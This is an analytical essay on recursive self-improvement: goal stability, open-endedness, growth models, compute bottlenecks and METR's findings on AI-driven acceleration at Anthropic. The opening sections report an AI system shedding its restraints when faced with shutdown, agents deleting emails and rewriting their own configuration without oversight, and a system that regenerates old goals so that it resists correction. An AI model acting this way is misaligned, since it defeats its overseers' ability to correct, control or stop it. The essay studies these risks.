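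In practice, Goertzel expects systems to mix metagoals. A system might keep its goals stable in uncertain conditions and let them evolve when it can manage the process. If it could neither survive nor grow under those rules, it could drop them and change itself more freely. An attempt to shut the system down might well meet that condition, so the restraints could disappear just when people most needed them. Goertzel calls it "foolish" to think that people could strongly constrain advanced self-modifying AI.

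### Goals that grow back

*Goals That Grow Back* extends the approach from a system's deliberate changes to damage it did not initiate. Goertzel distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A goal is stored if a sentence somewhere in the system states it, and stable if the system's deliberate changes do not lead away from it. A system possesses a goal if the rest of the system would regenerate the goal after someone deleted that sentence. An honest person's habits, memories and relationships, for example, would all tend to restore their honesty.

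Sheth and colleagues describe an incident that resembles an accidental version of this test. An AI agent called OpenClaw was working through a user's email inbox under an instruction to ask before acting. The instruction existed only as text in the agent's working memory, and was lost when the memory filled up and the agent compressed its contents. The agent then began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

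Goertzel's main result is that drift stays bounded if the repair between rewrites removes more drift than the next rewrite and any damage add. Suppose each round of repair cuts drift by 20%. With one round between rewrites, a system can absorb 0.05 of disruption per rewrite and keep drift below 0.25. With three rounds, it can absorb about 0.12. A rewrite does not have to bring the system closer to its goals, as long as there is enough time for repair.

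This claim can be tested, unlike most claims about goal preservation. Researchers could delete a goal and some of the memories that support it from a copy of a system, then measure how long the goal takes to return. As of July 2026, Goertzel had not yet run these experiments.

A reader points out in a comment on the post that the measure cannot distinguish damage from a justified revision. A system that firmly possessed a goal might treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal. If people had given it the wrong goal, this resilience would make the mistake much harder to fix.

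### What endless novelty means for an overseer

Overseers need to anticipate what a system will do, whether or not its goals change. Under Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, an overseer whose model of the system is fixed today will always meet a later artifact that is harder to predict. If the artifacts are versions of the system itself, there will always be a later version that is harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design".

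Learnability helps an overseer who keeps watching. In the coin-tossing walk, the expected squared error equals the number of steps since the overseer last looked. It never exceeds 10 for an overseer who looks every ten steps, but it reaches 1,000 by step 1,000 for one who looks only at the start. Even so, novelty and learnability do not guarantee that regular checks will be enough. If the steps grow so that step n adds n to the expected squared error, the walk is still novel and learnable, but even an overseer who looks after every step faces an expected squared error of 100 at step 100 and 1,000 at step 1,000.

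In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025, Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety check on an open-ended system expires because the artifacts it covered may not represent later ones. In their formal version, an overseer at a given time estimates that an earlier artifact's risk is acceptable but a later one's is not. This omits the worse case, in which the overseer wrongly estimates that the later artifact is safe too.

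Unpredictable artifacts are not necessarily harmful. A program that wrote stranger and stranger poems could satisfy the novelty condition without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values. Novelty is a reason to keep checking a system, but the danger also depends on the system's abilities and goals.

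They also argue that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They cite reports that OpenClaw passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. Those figures are consistent with a trade-off but do not show that it is unavoidable. A good verifier can ease the trade-off, at least for some risks. For example, a system that submits its work to a proof checker can work faster and on less familiar problems without getting more false theorems accepted.

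Their proposed remedies include limits on how much successive artifacts can differ, restrictions on real-world actions, and overseers that develop along with the system. The first has the same weakness as Goertzel's limit k, since small steps can add up. The third leaves open who would check the overseer, particularly as Sheth and colleagues suggest that it might be open-ended itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine dealt with a similar problem by testing each new reviewer against a fixed collection of correct verdicts, but this test may reveal little about how well a reviewer judges artifacts unlike any in the collection.

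Sheth and colleagues also consider the view, close to Goertzel's, that attempts to constrain open-ended systems may be futile or may spoil their benefits. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not a general restriction on development. This reasonably answers the worry about lost benefits, but it is less effective against the claim of futility, because analysis could reveal that nobody can control a particular system. In that case, their title implies that nobody should deploy it.

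Hughes and colleagues give people priority as observers for two reasons. They want artifacts that are valuable to people, which also narrows the search, and they are concerned about safety. An artificial superintelligence might have a much larger memory than any person, so it could keep finding its own work novel and learnable long after people had stopped understanding it. If the system were the only observer that counted, it could pass the test even if nobody could oversee it.

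They suggest designing systems that teach people about their discoveries and point out unexpected ones. But choosing people as the observer doesn't make a system intelligible, any more than excluding the paperclip maximiser from general intelligence makes it harmless. A system that outgrew human understanding could still keep running. The choice is more useful as a way to warn overseers, who could regularly test whether studying more of a system's history still improves their predictions, and pause the system when it no longer does.

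## Does self-improvement accelerate, and is there a ceiling?

An open-ended system need not speed up, because a process can go on forever while slowing down. A system that made its first discovery after one year, its second two years later, its third four years after that, and so on would never stop, but it would make only ten discoveries in its first 1,023 years. Good's intelligence explosion therefore requires better machines not only to keep coming but also to arrive quickly or improve in large steps.

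### Three kinds of growth

A simple equation describes how capability, I, might feed back into its own growth:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^p$$

The constant k sets the overall pace, and p is the strength of the feedback. When capability doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. Suppose I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
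| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 100 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. With p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With p = 1.5, growth is hyperbolic. The doublings take 5.9 years, 4.1, 2.9 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 20 years.

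"Accelerating" is ambiguous when p is between 0 and 1, because the yearly gains get larger while the percentage growth falls. If p is negative, even the yearly gains shrink. With p = −1, capability reaches only about 2.2 after 20 years, but it has no upper limit.

No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so the equation must fail before year 20 in the third case. It also assumes that k and p stay constant and that a single number can measure capability. The cases would be hard to tell apart in the first five years, when the highest and lowest values differ by only 14%.

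### What would explode?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's argument into premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow soon after AI (within decades), and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+ (again within decades). Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", which include disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of will to continue.

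The step to AI++ depends on the proportionality claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is at least 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough to increase capability a hundredfold. At one generation a year, this is ordinary exponential growth, so Chalmers's conclusion does not require p > 1.

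Repeated self-improvement produces large total gains only if the gain per generation doesn't shrink too fast. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers responds to the problem of diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in the resulting designs, as with Alan Turing and the computer. But Turing worked when the field was new, so the example is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines.

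Chalmers also discusses a speed explosion, which he traces to Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. In the growth equation, p is 2, because on faster computers each doubling adds more speed and also takes less time.

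Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, questioned whether a speed explosion would be an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society and everything around it ran 1,000 times faster, its members would notice no change, because their clocks would speed up too. People outside might be unable to follow it, and its messages would look like random noise if they were compressed as much as possible. Extra computing power could also be used to run more minds instead of better ones.

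This is a fair objection to treating speed as intelligence, but speed still matters. A society that did 1,000 years of research in one year could be far more powerful than its neighbours, even if its members were no cleverer.

### The top of the scale

No agent, not even the theoretical agent AIXI, can score above 1 on the Legg–Hutter measure, Υ. The score is a weighted sum of the agent's total reward in each environment. Each total is at most 1, and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because the measure uses programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, which is the share of infinite coin-toss sequences that begin with those 10 bits. No sequence can begin with two of these programs, so the shares add up to at most 1.

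On this scale, growth can only approach a ceiling. In an intelligence explosion, a system would approach that ceiling rapidly, and then its improvement would have to slow down.

A ceiling on an agent's score need not limit what it can do in practice. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes the project about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point per step takes the agent from almost always failing to usually succeeding. One could also measure capability by how many times the error rate has fallen tenfold, a number that can rise forever while the score stays below 100%.

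If people can run more copies of an agent, it can also become more powerful without becoming more intelligent, and its Legg–Hutter score stays the same. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

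Some limits do carry over to the real world. No agent can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent at noughts and crosses, or predict fair coin tosses more than half the time. Nobody knows how far people are from the limits in science or politics, and the Legg–Hutter measure can't be used to find out because no program can compute it exactly. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats the theoretical maximum of this measure as the endpoint of machine intelligence, but says that AI progress might continue to accelerate over the next few years.

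### Conditions for ruling out a runaway

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when one can rule out infinite capability in finite time. If capability grows at least as fast as aI^p, with p above 1, they show that it becomes infinite by time

$$T \le \frac{I(0)^{1-p}}{a\,(p-1)}$$

With I(0) = 1, a = 0.1 and p = 1.5, this gives the 20 years in the table. If p is at most 1 and the gain a stays bounded, this kind of runaway cannot happen. More generally, capability stays finite at every date if the times the system spends at each level of capability add up to infinity.

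Their framework also covers investment. Suppose an AI company's capital, K, earns returns that it reinvests, and also wears out:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = 0.1\,K^{1.5} - 0.2\,K$$

Below K = 4, the capital shrinks because wear exceeds reinvestment, and above 4 it grows without limit in finite time. Jafari and colleagues argue that money can cause runaway growth only if the exponent on reinvestment is above 1 and the company starts above such a threshold.

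They also derive ceilings from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a fixed power supply limits how many bits a data centre can erase each second. At room temperature, the limit for a one-gigawatt data centre is about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, which is high enough to allow enormous growth.

Even a proof that p is at most 1 would not show that a system is safe. With p = 1 and k = 2.3 a year, capability grows tenfold each year and a thousandfold in three, though it never becomes infinite. The controls Jafari and colleagues propose, such as caps on electrical power, may also be useful in that case, but they would have to target a particular level of capability.

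Their method for measuring p has a more basic problem. They propose to measure how quickly the rate of improvement rises as capability rises, with both on logarithmic scales. Suppose an index stands at 100 when it is gaining 10 points a year, and at 120 when it is gaining 20. The estimate is

$$p = \frac{\ln(20/10)}{\ln(120/100)} \approx 3.8$$

If the designers had set zero 100 points lower, the same systems would have scored 200 and 220, and the estimate would be 7.3. Jafari and colleagues claim that this slope does not depend on how one rescales the benchmark losses. But their scale sets capability to zero at a chosen reference date, so choosing a different date changes the slope.

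Their scale also has a ceiling. It measures capability as the natural logarithm of the factor by which a system's errors have fallen since a reference date, and errors cannot fall below an irreducible minimum. If errors at the reference date are four times that minimum, capability can never exceed ln 4, or about 1.4. Capability therefore cannot become infinite, whatever p seems to be, although their definition of a singularity also includes infinitely fast improvement at a finite level.

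### Where the feedback might weaken

Economists describe the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% increase in one thing raises another by about 0.5%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms affect later progress both directly and indirectly, by making AI systems more capable researchers. For example, a 1% improvement in algorithms might lower the rate of further progress by 0.4%, because the easy ideas are gone, and raise it by 1.5% through better AI researchers. Together these effects give p = 1.1. If a shortage of computing power cut the second effect to 1.2%, p would fall to 0.8, and growth would change from runaway to slower than exponential.

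Much therefore depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. A standard formula for research output, Y, from computing power C and labour L is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 C^{r} + \tfrac12 L^{r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's labour by 100 while its computing power stays the same. Output rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, 10-fold as σ approaches 1, and just under twofold if σ is 0.5. As σ approaches 0, the extra labour adds nothing.

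Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ with two models. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could drive rapid progress with a fixed supply of chips. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives a σ close to 0.

The disagreement comes from what counts as an experiment. If a company's computing power grows tenfold and its largest models also need ten times as much, the company can run no more full-scale tests than before. This limit matters greatly if ideas need full-scale tests, but much less if small models reliably predict which ideas will work on large ones. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they had limited data on wages and research computing. Their two estimates are best read as evidence that the answer depends on how an experiment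 is defined, rather than as firm forecasts.

Human labour can become the bottleneck instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI labour cheaper from shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Research tasks complement each other, so the tasks left to people limit the overall speedup. If people must still do tasks that made up 10% of the original work, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole project at most tenfold. Reducing the human share to 1% raises that limit to a hundredfold. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it does not resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

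Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year because hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Progress could slow because investment may not keep growing at that rate and high-quality data could run out, although they think systems might replace it with data from their own interactions. Tenfold yearly growth produces steady progress if each equal step in capability needs ten times the effective compute of the last, and exponential progress if capability grows in proportion to effective compute.

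They expect such frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity, but do not know when the slowdown would begin. Early data might give little warning. Suppose growth follows the p = 1.5 equation, except that friction cuts the growth rate by a percentage that rises in proportion to capability and reaches 100% at a capability of 1,000. At a capability of 10, the cut is only 1%, too little for a benchmark to detect.

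### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

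Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

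Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, staff estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual speed does not translate directly into company-wide progress.

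The 12-fold figure is not absurd, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers must speed up by much more than overall progress does. Part of AI progress comes from using more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments and labour matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. The calculation sets σ to 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two results. If σ were close to 0, AI labour could hardly have caused the doubling, so METR's finding is some evidence against the result near 0.

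Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, METR says, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

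### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect two years of normal progress in a single year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

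On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, a document released with its Mythos 5.2 model had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing concerns a trend rather than a single model.

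In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line earlier, with its models of 15 July. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the line had not been crossed by that date.

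Anthropic's announcement is close to a forecast that p is above 1, because the policy requires that the trend seem likely to bring greater acceleration. But the basis for the company's expectations is not public, and the filing does not specify how much acceleration it expects or when.

### Has p risen above 1?

The benchmark index has grown steadily while effective compute has grown exponentially, so each point on the index may represent a fixed percentage increase in the underlying capability. If so, the earlier trend looked like p = 1, and a doubling of the slope means the percentage growth rate doubled. That could happen because p is above 1, or because k jumped once and p is still 1.

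The two explanations have very different consequences. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate doubles each time the time left before growth becomes infinite halves. In the p = 1.5 example, the rate doubles over the first ten years, leaving ten more. If Anthropic's growth rate doubled smoothly between October 2025 and October 2026, the same equation would put infinity in October 2027, whatever the value of p. This helps explain why a doubling that sounds modest can produce alarming forecasts. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

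nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, argues for a single jump in a comment written after METR's report. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar amount. The later jump may therefore be the same reasoning breakthrough, arriving later at another company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. It compared how well straight and hyperbolic trends predicted unseen data, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

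METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025, but it attributes most of today's speed-up to AI. This could be true even if p is below 1. Good evidence that AI helps AI research shows that one part of the feedback is positive, but p also depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Growth in computing power and staff also makes p harder to estimate, because both can raise capability without any feedback.

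METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident. If growth is hyperbolic and the rate of progress doubled smoothly over the past year, the rate should double again by about April 2027 and once more by July. If the rate instead rose in a single jump, it should stay roughly where it is. By April the two predictions would differ by a factor of two, slightly less than the ratio between 1.3 and 3, both of which METR would find unsurprising today.
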